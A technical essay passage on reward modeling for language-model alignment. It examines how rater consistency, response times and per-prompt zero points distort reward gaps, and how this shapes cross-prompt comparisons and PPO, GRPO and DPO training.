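m = prediction loss on the rejected response − prediction loss on the chosen response.

The "act-adaptive margin" is large when the network predicts the chosen response much more easily than the rejected one, and training then pushes for a wider gap. The full method, which also adds pairs the model selects itself, ranked responses 13% better than an ordinary reward model.

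However, the margin measures the network's confidence, not how strongly people prefer a response. A layout that everyone mildly prefers may be very easy to predict. As written, the formula also adds up the loss over the whole text, so a rejected response can get a larger margin just by being longer. The method may make training more efficient, but its gaps aren't a reliable measure of human preference strength.

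### Timing the choice

People tend to decide faster when one option is much better. The standard account is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up at a rate equal to the utility difference u, plus random noise, until it reaches a boundary at a or −a. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, apply it to reward models. The win probability is σ(2au), so 2a takes the place of λ, and the average decision time is

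a · tanh(au) / u.

Response times still help measure preference strength when nearly every choice goes the same way. With a = 1, raising u from 2 to 4 moves the win probability only from 98.2% to 99.97%, but it cuts the average time from 0.48 to 0.25. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for rewards that are a weighted sum of features, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially when response times are included.

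Response times can also be used to distinguish the two cases with an 88% win rate. Raters with u = 4 and λ = 0.5 would answer 16 times as fast as raters with u = 1 and λ = 2, because they settle for much less evidence. But this works only if λ is low because the raters are hasty. If λ is low because their evidence is noisier, response times can't be used to separate the cases, since doubling the utility difference, the noise and the boundary together changes neither the choices nor the times.

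*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) makes a much weaker assumption, only that a larger momentary difference in utility produces a faster answer. If a is chosen over b with probability p above one half, and choices of b are not too fast, then a has the higher average utility whatever the shape of the noise. "Not too fast" means that, for every time t, the share of all b-choices made by t is at most p/(1 − p) times the share of all a-choices made by t.

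Suppose 60% of raters prefer the dangerous painkiller answer by 1 unit and 40% prefer the warning by 5 units. The 40% would answer first, so the condition fails, and the developer has no grounds for treating the majority's preferred answer as better on average.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also show how to rank preferences by strength when noise is symmetric. The right measure is the response time at the (1 − p)/p percentile, where p is the win rate. This is the 33rd percentile for a 75% win rate and the 67th for a 60% one. Comparing mean or median times can give the wrong order.

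Real response times have helped in simple tasks. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) applied them to an experiment in which people chose between payments at different dates. Including the times improved predictions and affected the estimated preferences. Most of the evidence that response times help reward models comes from simulated times. Sawarni and colleagues generated all their response times from the drift-diffusion model, including those for a dataset of image preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues, also using simulated times, matched an ordinary model's accuracy with 61% to 83% of the data.

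When they turned to the real response times in MultiPref, they found no useful signal, even after comparing times only within one annotator and among texts of similar length. They suspect the labeling form is the reason, because the recorded time may include the time annotators spent stating the strength of their preference, rating separate qualities and justifying their choice. A fair test of response times would record the moment of choice before showing any further questions. It would also estimate reading time separately, since two long answers take a while to read even when the winner is obvious.

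## Comparing rewards across prompts and domains

Measuring preference strength takes extra labels, and some developers don't need it. Picking the best of several responses to one prompt requires only ranking them correctly. Most other uses compare gaps or scores from different prompts, and unequal consistency and the arbitrary zero point of each prompt's scores can distort those comparisons.

| Use of the reward model | Does unequal λ matter? | Do zero points matter? |
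|---|---|---|
| Picking the best response to one prompt | No | No |
| Comparing two language models' average scores on the same prompts | Yes | No |
| Comparing average scores on different sets of prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping preference pairs whose gap exceeds a cutoff | Yes | No |
| Keeping responses whose score exceeds a cutoff | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing which prompts to improve, by the gap between good and typical responses | Yes | No |
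| Abstaining when even the best response scores low | Yes | Yes |
| Adding several reward models together | Yes | No |

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) sorts several of these uses by whether adding a constant to every score on a prompt would change the result. The column on λ follows from the earlier arithmetic.

Adding scores from different reward models requires a common scale, even on a single prompt. Suppose a helpfulness model is trained on raters with λ = 2 and a safety model on raters with λ = 0.5. If one response is better than another by 1 unit on helpfulness but worse by 3 on safety, the first model scores it 2 points higher and the second scores it 1.5 points lower, so it has the higher total. Fixed weights can correct this if each model's λ is the same on every prompt.

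### A cutoff that keeps the weaker preference

A developer who wants to drop preference pairs in which one response is only slightly better might keep only those with a reward gap of at least 1.0.

| | Utility difference | λ | Win probability | Reward gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding pair | 0.8 | 2 | 83% | 1.6 | Kept |
| Medical-ethics pair | 2 | 0.4 | 69% | 0.8 | Dropped |

The cutoff keeps the weaker preference and drops the stronger one because it corresponds to a utility difference of 0.5 in coding but 2.5 in medical ethics. Lowering it to 0.7 would keep the ethics pair but also let in coding pairs with a difference of only 0.35. To apply the same standard to both domains, say a utility difference of 1, the developer would need a cutoff of 2 for coding and 0.4 for ethics, and would have to know λ to calculate them.

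Average rewards are distorted in the same way. If a new version of a language model gives the better coding answer but the worse ethics answer, its average reward over the two prompts rises by 0.4 while its average utility falls by 0.6.

The cutoff of 1.0 is fine for some purposes, such as when a developer wants to abstain whenever raters would probably disagree about which of the top two responses is better. That decision depends on the win probability, which a well-calibrated gap gives for any value of λ.

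### Each prompt's zero point

Suppose the coding answers score 3.0 and 1.4, and the ethics answers score 0.5 and −0.3. Adding 3 to both ethics scores leaves their gap at 0.8 and fits the training labels equally well. But a score cutoff of 1.0 rejects both ethics answers before the change and keeps both after it. Knowing every λ wouldn't prevent this, because the labels don't determine the added constant even when all raters are equally consistent. Fixing the zero points alone wouldn't correct the misleading gaps of 1.6 and 0.8.

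Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, encountered the free constant when they combined several reward models to make errors less likely. A cautious way to combine them is to take the lowest score each response receives. If one model scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them −1.5 and 1.5, the lowest scores are −1.5 and 0, so the second response wins. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores changes none of its preferences, but the lowest scores become 1 and 0, so the first response wins.

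One way to make reward models comparable with each other is to add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls the pair's average toward zero. This doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, because a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones both end up centered on zero.

In practice the zero points aren't random, since one network scores every prompt. Using the HelpSteer dataset, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged reward-model scores over half of each prompt's responses and human ratings over the other half. The two averages correlated at 0.22 to 0.31 across prompts, not far below the 0.38 between human ratings of the two halves. So the scores contain some information about which prompts have good answers, even though the usual training doesn't require it.

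They also seem to include artifacts. On the later HelpSteer2 dataset, every released reward model tested scored responses to longer prompts lower, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings hardly differed. A score cutoff that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2, for five of the six main models. A cutoff chosen on one dataset will therefore probably need to be reset for another.

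*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) uses scores on hard prompts, where the language model rarely produces an acceptable answer, to set cutoffs for abstaining. It raises the cutoff as the number of candidates grows, because the best of many bad responses can score well by luck. If the cutoff for a single response is above 90% of bad responses' scores, the cutoff for the best of 16 must be above 99.3% of them to be as reliable. These cutoffs carry over to other prompts only if scores on those prompts have the same zero point and scale.

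### Ranking within each prompt

The simplest remedy is to compare responses only within each prompt, for example by keeping the top 30% of responses to every prompt. This selection depends only on the order of the scores, so neither λ nor the zero point affects it. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) does something similar when deciding whether to keep generating responses. It found that median scores varied widely across 100 prompts, so it compares each response with a percentile of the scores for the same prompt.

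The drawback of selecting within each prompt is that it keeps as many answers from a prompt with four poor ones as from a prompt with four good ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured a related drawback. They used reward models to select the best 30% of responses from 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, and checked the selections against human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. They repeated this after subtracting from each score the average score of 12 other responses to the same prompt. The subtraction removes each prompt's zero point and leaves the order within the prompt unchanged.

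Responses chosen by raw score had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. Subtracting each prompt's average score lowered the average rating of the chosen responses for all six main models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The worst-affected model lost about three quarters of its advantage over random choice. Nearly all the possible improvement would have come from choosing the right prompts. Selecting the best number of responses from each prompt, while keeping each model's order within prompts, would have added 0.36 to 0.48 points. Ordering the responses within prompts perfectly as well would have added only about 0.05 more.

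Those figures treat one person's rating of each response as the truth, so part of the apparent room for improvement is noise. Better-rated data may also matter less than it seems. When the researchers fine-tuned small language models on data chosen with and without the subtraction, AI judges preferred neither. And the experiment removes only zero points, so it doesn't show what evening out λ would do. (Subtracting a group's average is also common in reinforcement learning, where it cancels the free constants, as *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes.)

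### Standardizing by domain

A developer who wants to keep some comparison across domains may standardize the gaps, dividing each by the typical gap in its domain. If λ is constant within a domain, then

typical gap = λ × typical utility difference,

so the division cancels λ. Unfortunately, it also cancels the typical utility difference. Suppose the coding and ethics pairs above are typical of their domains. Dividing 1.6 by 1.6 and 0.8 by 0.8 gives 1 for both. The ethics pair no longer looks half as important as the coding pair, but it should look 2.5 times as important. Standardizing assumes that the average choice in every domain matters equally, which is a strange thing to assume about code style and medical ethics.

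The result also depends on which responses the developer collected. If all the coding answers come from one strong model and barely differ, the division makes trivial differences between them look as large as serious differences in other domains.

Standardizing whole scores does more damage because it also subtracts the domain's average, so a language model that answers coding questions well and ethics questions badly appears equally good at both. The subtraction also doesn't solve the zero-point problem, because it removes only one constant per domain, and each prompt can have its own free constant.

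Standardizing makes sense when the developer knows how much a typical difference matters in each domain and rescales the standardized gaps to match. If graded ratings show that the typical difference in ethics is 2.5 times the one in coding, multiplying the standardized ethics gaps by 2.5 restores the right ratio. A developer who only wants a balanced dataset can set a quota for each domain instead.

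### Training on ratings of single responses

Ratings of single responses can supply the zero points, provided that raters use the scale in the same way on every prompt, which is also what anchors shared across prompts require. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models on groups of four rated responses. One version learned to match each prompt's average rating, another learned from averages shuffled among prompts, and a third learned only the differences within each prompt. On 1,123 new prompts, the larger models (1.7 billion parameters) did as follows:

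| Prompt averages in training | Average rating of the chosen 30% | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| Shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| None | 3.23 | 76.1% |

The model with the best accuracy within prompts was the worst, by a small margin, at choosing across prompts. Benchmarks that only compare responses to the same prompt would have ranked it first.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) get their ratings from users' follow-up messages. An AI model sorted these messages by level of satisfaction, and the reward model learned from 186,000 examples to predict the level, from 1 to 4. Peng and colleagues report that its scores predict users' reactions across conversations better than conventional reward models' scores do. On HelpSteer, though, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that it chose responses with an average rating of 3.24, no better than the others.

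User satisfaction also means different things on different prompts. People who ask for something harmful are often unhappy with a proper refusal. After Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 such labels, the smaller model's accuracy at preferring proper refusals rose from 28.5% to 90.4%.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Raters could compare responses to different prompts instead of rating single responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that the Bradley–Terry model does not require the two responses to share a prompt.

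Sun and colleagues' main argument for comparing responses to different prompts is that raters label these pairs more accurately. Raters make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in quality, and responses to different prompts tend to differ more because the language model answers some prompts better than others. Sun and colleagues prove this for utilities that follow a symmetric distribution with one peak, such as a bell curve, as long as raters' accuracy rises with the difference in utility at a diminishing rate.

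Here are their figures for bell curves. The variance is that of the utility difference multiplied by λ. (The paper attaches these percentages to the variance of a single response's utility, but they match the variance of the difference.)

| Variance | Labels that favor the better response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% |
| 4 | 77.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% |

If prompts differ in average quality as much as responses to one prompt differ from each other, comparing across prompts doubles the variance in quality. If the variance rises from 1 to 2, for example, accuracy rises by 5 points, assuming λ stays the same. If responses to different prompts are harder to compare and λ falls by more than 29%, the gain disappears.

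The experiments used responses from six language models to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, with 40,000 labels per reward model in the main comparison. An existing reward model served as the annotator, with noise added at λ = 1. Each new reward model then picked the best of 500 responses to a prompt, and the existing model scored the picks. Training on cross-prompt comparisons led to higher-scoring picks across both datasets and three kinds of reward model.

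To find out why, Sun and colleagues generated ten responses per prompt and built two artificial datasets. In the first, each same-prompt pair consisted of the two middle-ranked responses. Ordinary training on these pairs often produced useless reward models, and adding cross-prompt comparisons helped a lot. In the second, each pair consisted of the best and worst responses, and cross-prompt comparisons made little difference. Randomly chosen pairs resembled the middle-ranked ones, so the benefit may be common in practice.

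None of this tests whether scores become comparable across prompts, because picking the best of 500 responses to one prompt doesn't require a common scale. The simulated annotator also gave every response a single number, so it could easily compare a poem with an answer to a tax question. If it had learned those numbers from same-prompt comparisons, its zero point for each prompt was arbitrary, and the new models learned the differences between zero points as if they were differences in quality.

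In principle, though, cross-prompt comparisons can determine both zero points and scale. Suppose the coding answers have utilities of 2.8 and 2.0, the ethics answers have utilities of 3 and 1, and raters have λ = 0.5 whenever they compare code with ethics. The better coding answer has log-odds of −0.1 against the better ethics answer and 0.9 against the worse one, so the gap between the ethics answers is 1.0. The worse coding answer has log-odds of 0.5 against the worse ethics answer, so the gap between the coding answers is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The ratio of the gaps is 2.5, the same as the ratio of the utility gaps.

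Mixing these cross-prompt labels with ordinary same-prompt ones would distort the result, because the same-prompt labels would still push the gaps toward 1.6 and 0.8. To avoid this, the developer would have to estimate a separate λ for each kind of comparison or train on the cross-prompt labels alone.

### What raters can judge

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collected 2,000 comparisons from people, some within prompts and some across them. This is how often annotators agreed:

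| | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 69% | 62% |
| Helpful answers | 70.1% | 68.8% |

People can evidently do the task. If the differences were larger and λ stayed the same, they should agree more often, but they don't, and for summaries they agreed less often. This suggests that λ is lower across prompts, at least for summaries, though the comparison with theory is rough because people could call a tie.

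The cross-prompt judgments also added information. When two responses had both won or both lost their same-prompt comparisons, annotators still preferred one of them 71% of the time. For example, an annotator preferred a suggestion to bathe an itchy dog over a refusal to give a chili recipe, although both had lost their original comparisons. When annotators compared a winner from one prompt with a loser from another, they preferred the loser 19% of the time. Bansal and colleagues then trained a language model on ChatGPT's labels, half of them cross-prompt. With ChatGPT also as the judge, the model won 71.9% of comparisons with reference summaries, 4.2 points more than a model trained by DPO on the same number of same-prompt labels.

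Bansal and colleagues themselves doubt that every pairing makes sense. In their example, a rater comparing an answer about cooking fried rice with one about stealing a neighbor's wifi may just react to the requests rather than the answers.

A bigger difficulty is that the question measures how well each response answers its own prompt. The AI judge had to apply that standard, and the annotators' explanations suggest they did too. By that standard, a perfect packing list beats a decent but incomplete warning about an overdose. The resulting scores could help a developer filter out bad answers, but they wouldn't show which prompts matter most.

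For that purpose, the rater should compare improvements. The developer could offer a choice between the better coding answer with the worse ethics answer, and the worse coding answer with the better ethics answer. The zero points cancel because each option contains one response to each prompt. If the utility differences are 0.8 for coding and 2 for ethics, any rater whose choices follow utility will choose the better ethics answer more often than not, however low their λ. Enough of these choices would rank the two domains correctly by importance, but each choice requires the rater to read four responses.

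## How flattened gaps change what policy training does

When developers train a language model against a reward model, nobody has to set a score cutoff, but the size of the gaps still determines how much the model's behavior changes on each prompt. The usual objective for a prompt is

average reward − β · KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β (unrelated to the calibration slope) sets the size of the penalty for moving them. The starting model has usually learned from example answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate.

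### A smaller gap acts like a stronger penalty

If the model could adjust its answers to each prompt independently, the best response probabilities would be

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π₀ is the starting model. For two responses, this means

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + gap / β.

A constant added to all the scores on a prompt cancels, so arbitrary zero points do no harm here. But if the reward is λ times the utility u, λ stays in the exponent, which becomes λu/β, or u divided by β/λ. Flattening the rewards on some prompts therefore has the same effect on the optimum as training on the true utilities with the penalty raised to β/λ on those prompts only.

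Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often, their utilities differ by 2, and β = 1.

| λ | Reward gap | Equivalent penalty | Better response after training | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.33 nats |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 65% | 0.04 nats |

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The model moves about an eighth as far in the second case, although the difference in quality between the responses is the same.

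Training therefore changes the model most where labels are consistent. In the earlier example, the coding answers differed by 0.8 units of utility with λ = 2, and the medical-ethics answers by 2 units with λ = 0.4. If both answers in each pair start out equally likely and β = 1, training raises the probability of the better coding answer to 83% and of the better ethics answer to 69%. With λ = 1 for both pairs, these probabilities would be 69% and 88%.

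A weaker penalty removes much of this difference. At β = 0.1, even the flattened gap of 0.6 raises the better response's probability from 50% to 99.8%. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimization also magnifies small gaps caused by errors in combining raters' preferences.

Flattening matters more when the starting model strongly favors one response. Suppose the model refuses a borderline medical question 99% of the time, a helpful answer is better by 2 units, and β = 0.2. Training raises the probability of the helpful answer from 1% to 99.6% with λ = 1, but only to 17% with λ = 0.3.

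There is also a second effect, which the formula for the optimum leaves out. With flattened rewards, the objective on a prompt equals

λ · (average utility − (β/λ) · KL).

The λ in front makes no difference if the model can treat each prompt separately. In a real network, prompts share parameters, so an update that improves the answer to one prompt may worsen the answer to another. The λ then acts as a weight, and prompts with inconsistent labels count for less in these trade-offs.

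### Low reward variance slows training

Developers usually stop after a few passes over the prompts, so the speed of improvement matters as well as the optimum. Speed depends on the reward variance, which is how much the scores vary among the language model's responses to one prompt. For two responses with probabilities p and 1 − p, the variance is p(1 − p) times the squared gap. In the table above, it is 1 at λ = 1 and 0.09 at λ = 0.3.

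Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the training time t needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount satisfies

t ≥ C · V^(−1/3),

where V is the reward variance under the starting model, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the size of the improvement, the penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The result holds even if we measure improvement by true utility instead of by the reward model's scores. When the variance is low, the gradient is small, and so are the higher derivatives that would let it grow quickly.

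Because of the cube root, cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time, and multiplying every reward by 0.3 raises that time by a factor of 2.2. The experiments are a better guide to practice, because this is only a lower bound and C shrinks with the square of the maximum response length, so the actual time may be far longer.

Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with rewards from several sources. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the ground truth. They trained five new reward models on different mixtures of responses from Pythia and the UltraFeedback dataset, then made another by compressing the ground-truth scores without changing their order. They put all the models' scores on a common scale before comparing them.

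| Source of reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version ranked every pair correctly, but the language model's ground-truth reward rose much more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes, one of the learned reward models even worked better than the ground truth itself. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the increase in ground truth. Accuracy on Pythia's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the latter. (These correlations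 come from about half a dozen reward models, so the exact values mean little.)

High variance helps only if the reward model is accurate enough. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores but no advantage in ground-truth reward. In longer runs, training on learned reward models made ground-truth reward level off sooner and sometimes fall.

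### From the average to a single prompt

V in the theorem is an average over the whole training set, so the theorem does not imply that training will be slow on contested prompts in particular. If a tenth of the prompts are contested and have λ = 0.3, and the rest keep a variance of 1, V falls from 1 to 0.91. The minimum time then rises by only 3%, even if the model learns almost nothing on the contested prompts.

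In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove that a single prompt's reward gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards, raised to the power 2/3. The effect of pure flattening can be calculated exactly. The gradient of average reward is proportional to the rewards, so multiplying a prompt's rewards by 0.3 also multiplies its gradient by 0.3. Adam, the standard optimizer, doesn't correct this, because it rescales the gradient for the whole batch and leaves each prompt's share unchanged.

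In experiments with GPT-2 and T5, small models even then, three of seven datasets contained many prompts with poor rewards and almost no variance, and reinforcement learning barely improved the answers to those prompts. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance while training AI agents. The gradient from the task reward rose steadily with the variance, but the gradient from the KL penalty and a term that encourages varied output was the same in every group. On the prompts with the least variance, those two terms accounted for nearly all of the update. The tasks included planning, mathematics and web navigation, so the rewards didn't come from human preferences, but the same arithmetic should apply to rewards that do.

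The push toward the better response is weaker still when the starting model strongly favors one response. With two responses, the push is proportional to p(1 − p) times the reward gap, where p is the model's probability of giving the better response. This product is 0.5 when p starts at 50% and the gap is 2. If inconsistent labels shrink the gap to 0.6 and p starts at 1%, the product is only 0.006, about 84 times smaller.

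Training on other prompts may also change how the model responds to prompts with flattened rewards. A model that learns to be more helpful on chemistry questions may also refuse fewer medical ones. None of these experiments flattened the rewards on only some prompts, so we don't know how much this spillover makes up for a weak training signal.

### Caution or inertia on value-laden prompts

People often disagree about when a chatbot should refuse, how it should discuss politics and what it should say about medical ethics. If the reward gaps there are small, training will leave the starting model's behavior mostly as it was. (They may not be small, since the reward models in *Diverging Preferences* stayed almost as decisive on contested pairs as on agreed ones.)

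There is a good case for weak pressure. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one stance on immigration and 40% prefer another. If the starting model expresses each stance equally often and β = 1, the trained model will express the first stance 60% of the time. Much stronger pressure would make it express that stance almost always, because of a modest majority among the people the developer happened to hire. A reward model is also likely to make more mistakes where its training labels conflict, and weak pressure limits the damage by keeping the trained model close to the starting model.

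In the painkiller question, the gap was 0.41 but the average utility difference was 2.6. If a model starts out equally likely to give the warning or omit it, and β = 1, training on the gap would make it give the warning 60% of the time, compared with 93% if it were trained on average utility. The smaller gap therefore makes the model less cautious.

The case for weak pressure also assumes that the starting model is a reasonable default, but there is evidence that its leanings are fairly arbitrary. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared Meta's Llama models with Google's Gemma models. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama models leaned more toward "Freedom" and the Gemma models toward "Love" in all 21 pairings. The two families already differed in this way after pretraining, before instruction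 training. Reward models built on them differed similarly, even when developers used identical preference data. The leaning can therefore enter through both the starting model and the reward model meant to correct it.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (*Value Drifts*, 2025) tracked models' stances through training by asking them 550 questions on topics such as abortion and immigration. The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning had a large effect. On immigration, fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral stance by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised that probability by 1 point and the probability of support by 15. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, the model in those conversations. If so, a neutral answer on immigration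 may have been copied from an older chatbot without any rater having chosen it.

Preference training on two standard datasets mostly preserved these stances. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, though support for climate action rose by 20 points with PPO and by 27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't use the starting model in its loss. They attribute the stability to the datasets, whose chosen and rejected responses usually expressed similar values and differed in style. Since this cause is different from rater disagreement, the runs don't show that flattened gaps preserve a model's stances.

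A second experiment ruled out that explanation. The researchers generated pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it, and always labeled the same side as better. PPO still moved support on immigration by no more than 2 points, whichever side the labels favored, while DPO raised it by 53 points when the labels favored support. With a smaller β, and so a weaker penalty, PPO moved the model further. A strong penalty can thus preserve the starting stance even when the labels are perfectly consistent, and flattened gaps would strengthen this effect.

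Weak training pressure leaves the policy close to the starting model, which is cautious only if someone has checked what that model does and would accept it as the default. The reason for the small reward gap also matters, because careless labeling can shrink a gap even when there is no reason for restraint.

### Standardizing rewards within each prompt

One popular training method removes the scale of the rewards altogether. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt and gives each one an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

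advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Like standardizing by domain, the division cancels the size of the utility difference along with λ. If half the packing lists in a group have bullet points, the advantages are about +1 and −1. The advantages are the same for a group split evenly between responses that give a warning and responses that give a dangerous dose.

Standardizing also magnifies noise. Suppose seven of the eight responses in a group get the same reward and the eighth gets slightly more. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, calculates that the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, however small the difference. If the difference is no larger than the error in the rewards, training still makes a full-sized update, in a direction set by chance.

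*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) treats each reward-model score as true utility plus noise. Suppose the utilities in a group have a standard deviation of 1 before they are multiplied by λ, and the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 0.3 on every prompt. At λ = 1, noise makes up 8% of the variance in the scores. At λ = 0.3 it makes up half, and at λ = 0.1 it makes up 90%. GRPO rescales all three groups to the same total variance, so the prompts with the least consistent labels produce the noisiest updates, and those updates get full weight.

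Li and colleagues tested the effect by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 WildChat prompts with and without the division. Removing it raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative-writing prompts from another benchmark. On mathematics, where a program checks the answers and the rewards contain no noise, the division made little difference. These results fit the theory, but the win rates, which GPT-4o judged, are averages over all prompts and don't show whether the improvement came from prompts with flattened gaps.

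Most work on this bias concerns mathematics. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. It proposes Dr. GRPO, which removes the division but also drops a correction for response length, so its results don't isolate the effect of the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) isolates that effect mathematically, showing that dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective while subtracting the group average does not.

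With right-or-wrong rewards, the distortion is modest. In a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is between 0.354 and 0.535, so one such group can get at most 1.51 times the weight of another. Reward-model scores have no such minimum standard deviation, so a group with a standard deviation of 0.05 is magnified 20 times as much as a group with a standard deviation of 1.

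A developer can instead divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps small differences small, but prompts with a low λ again get weak updates. When training their agents, Wang and colleagues dropped the prompts with the least reward variance before each update, which improved performance across their tasks. Doing this with value-laden prompts would remove the flattened cases from training, so the starting model's habits would remain unless training on other prompts changed them.

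### Transforming rewards and varying the penalty

Multiplying every reward by the same constant doesn't help. It raises the variance, but it also amplifies the noise in the gradient and leaves the ratio between domains unchanged. Razin, Wang and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends as before.

A transformation that bends the scale can narrow the ratio. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes "Preference As Reward", which replaces a response's score with its average win probability against several reference responses:

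new reward = average of σ(score − reference score).

This reward can't exceed 1, so it compresses large gaps more than small ones. Suppose there is a single reference response, and it scores the same as the worse response. For a utility difference of 2, gaps of 2 and 0.6 become 0.38 and 0.15, and their ratio falls from 3.3 to 2.6. For a utility difference of 6, gaps of 6 and 1.8 become 0.50 and 0.36, and their ratio falls from 3.3 to 1.4. The method therefore evens out differences in λ fairly well when one response is much better, but hardly at all when the two are close.

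Turning rewards into win probabilities is meant to stop a language model from exploiting errors at the top of the reward scale, not to recover preference strength. It commits the developer to measuring agreement. With this conversion, the bullet points would be worth 0.45 and the warning 0.10.

A developer can correct for λ directly by using a different penalty in each domain. Setting each penalty to λβ cancels the flattening at the optimum. For the coding and ethics pairs, penalties of 2 and 0.4 give the better answers probabilities of 69% and 88%, the same as with λ = 1 on both. However, the ethics prompts would still have less weight in trade-offs with other prompts. Dividing the rewards by λ and keeping a single β fixes both the flattening and the lower weight.

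Either correction requires an estimate of λ for each domain, and choices alone aren't enough to estimate it. Both also amplify the reward model's errors. If it overrates an answer by 0.3, the error adds 0.3 to the answer's log-odds at a penalty of 1 and 0.75 at a penalty of 0.4.

Lowering the penalty to correct for careless raters does harm if the raters actually disagree. In a population split 60 to 40, where every rater is certain, lowering the penalty from 1 to 0.2 makes the policy give the majority's preferred response 88% of the time instead of 60%. Repeated labels can help the developer tell disagreement from carelessness. Information about how strongly raters prefer a response is more useful, where it is available. One method gets this information by anchoring rewards to judgments of single responses, and its rewards worked well in PPO.

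### Direct preference optimization

DPO skips the reward model, but it doesn't avoid the problem. It treats β times the change in a pair's log-odds, from the starting model to the trained one, as the reward gap, and fits this gap to the labels. If a share p of raters choose the better response, the best fit satisfies

β · (log-odds after − log-odds before) = log(p / (1 − p)).

The right-hand side is λ times the utility difference, so the optimum is the same as before. With β = 1 and an even start, the pair with λ = 0.3 again ends at 65%. The developer also has no separate scores to inspect or rescale before they affect the language model.

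Using a different β for each domain is less straightforward in DPO. At the start of training, the push on a pair is β(p − ½). Lowering β from 1 to 0.3 on the flattened pair moves the optimum from 65% to 88%, but it also cuts the initial push from 0.15 to 0.04. If training stops early, the correction could therefore leave the model closer to where it started. Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO changed models' stances less with a smaller β, the opposite of what the change in the optimum would suggest, possibly because training stopped short of the optimum. A developer who lowers β on inconsistent pairs would need to give those pairs more weight in the loss or train on them for longer, but either makes it easier for the model to memorize their noisy labels.

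## Recalibrating win probabilities for a different population

Developers often reuse a reward model for people who didn't help label its training data, for instance when a chatbot launches in another country. Its reward gaps then reflect the original raters' tastes and consistency. Estimating λ for each source during training doesn't solve this, because the new population isn't one of those sources.

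The developer can collect fresh labels from the new people and adjust the gaps to match. From least change to most, the options are:

| Adjustment | What it assumes about the new raters | Fresh labels that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same tastes and same consistency | The best-fitting multiplier is clearly not 1 |
| One multiplier on all gaps | Same tastes, different consistency | Length or another feature still helps predict choices |
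| Multiplier plus offsets | Tastes differ only on features the developer has named | The best-fitting multiplier differs between domains or raters |
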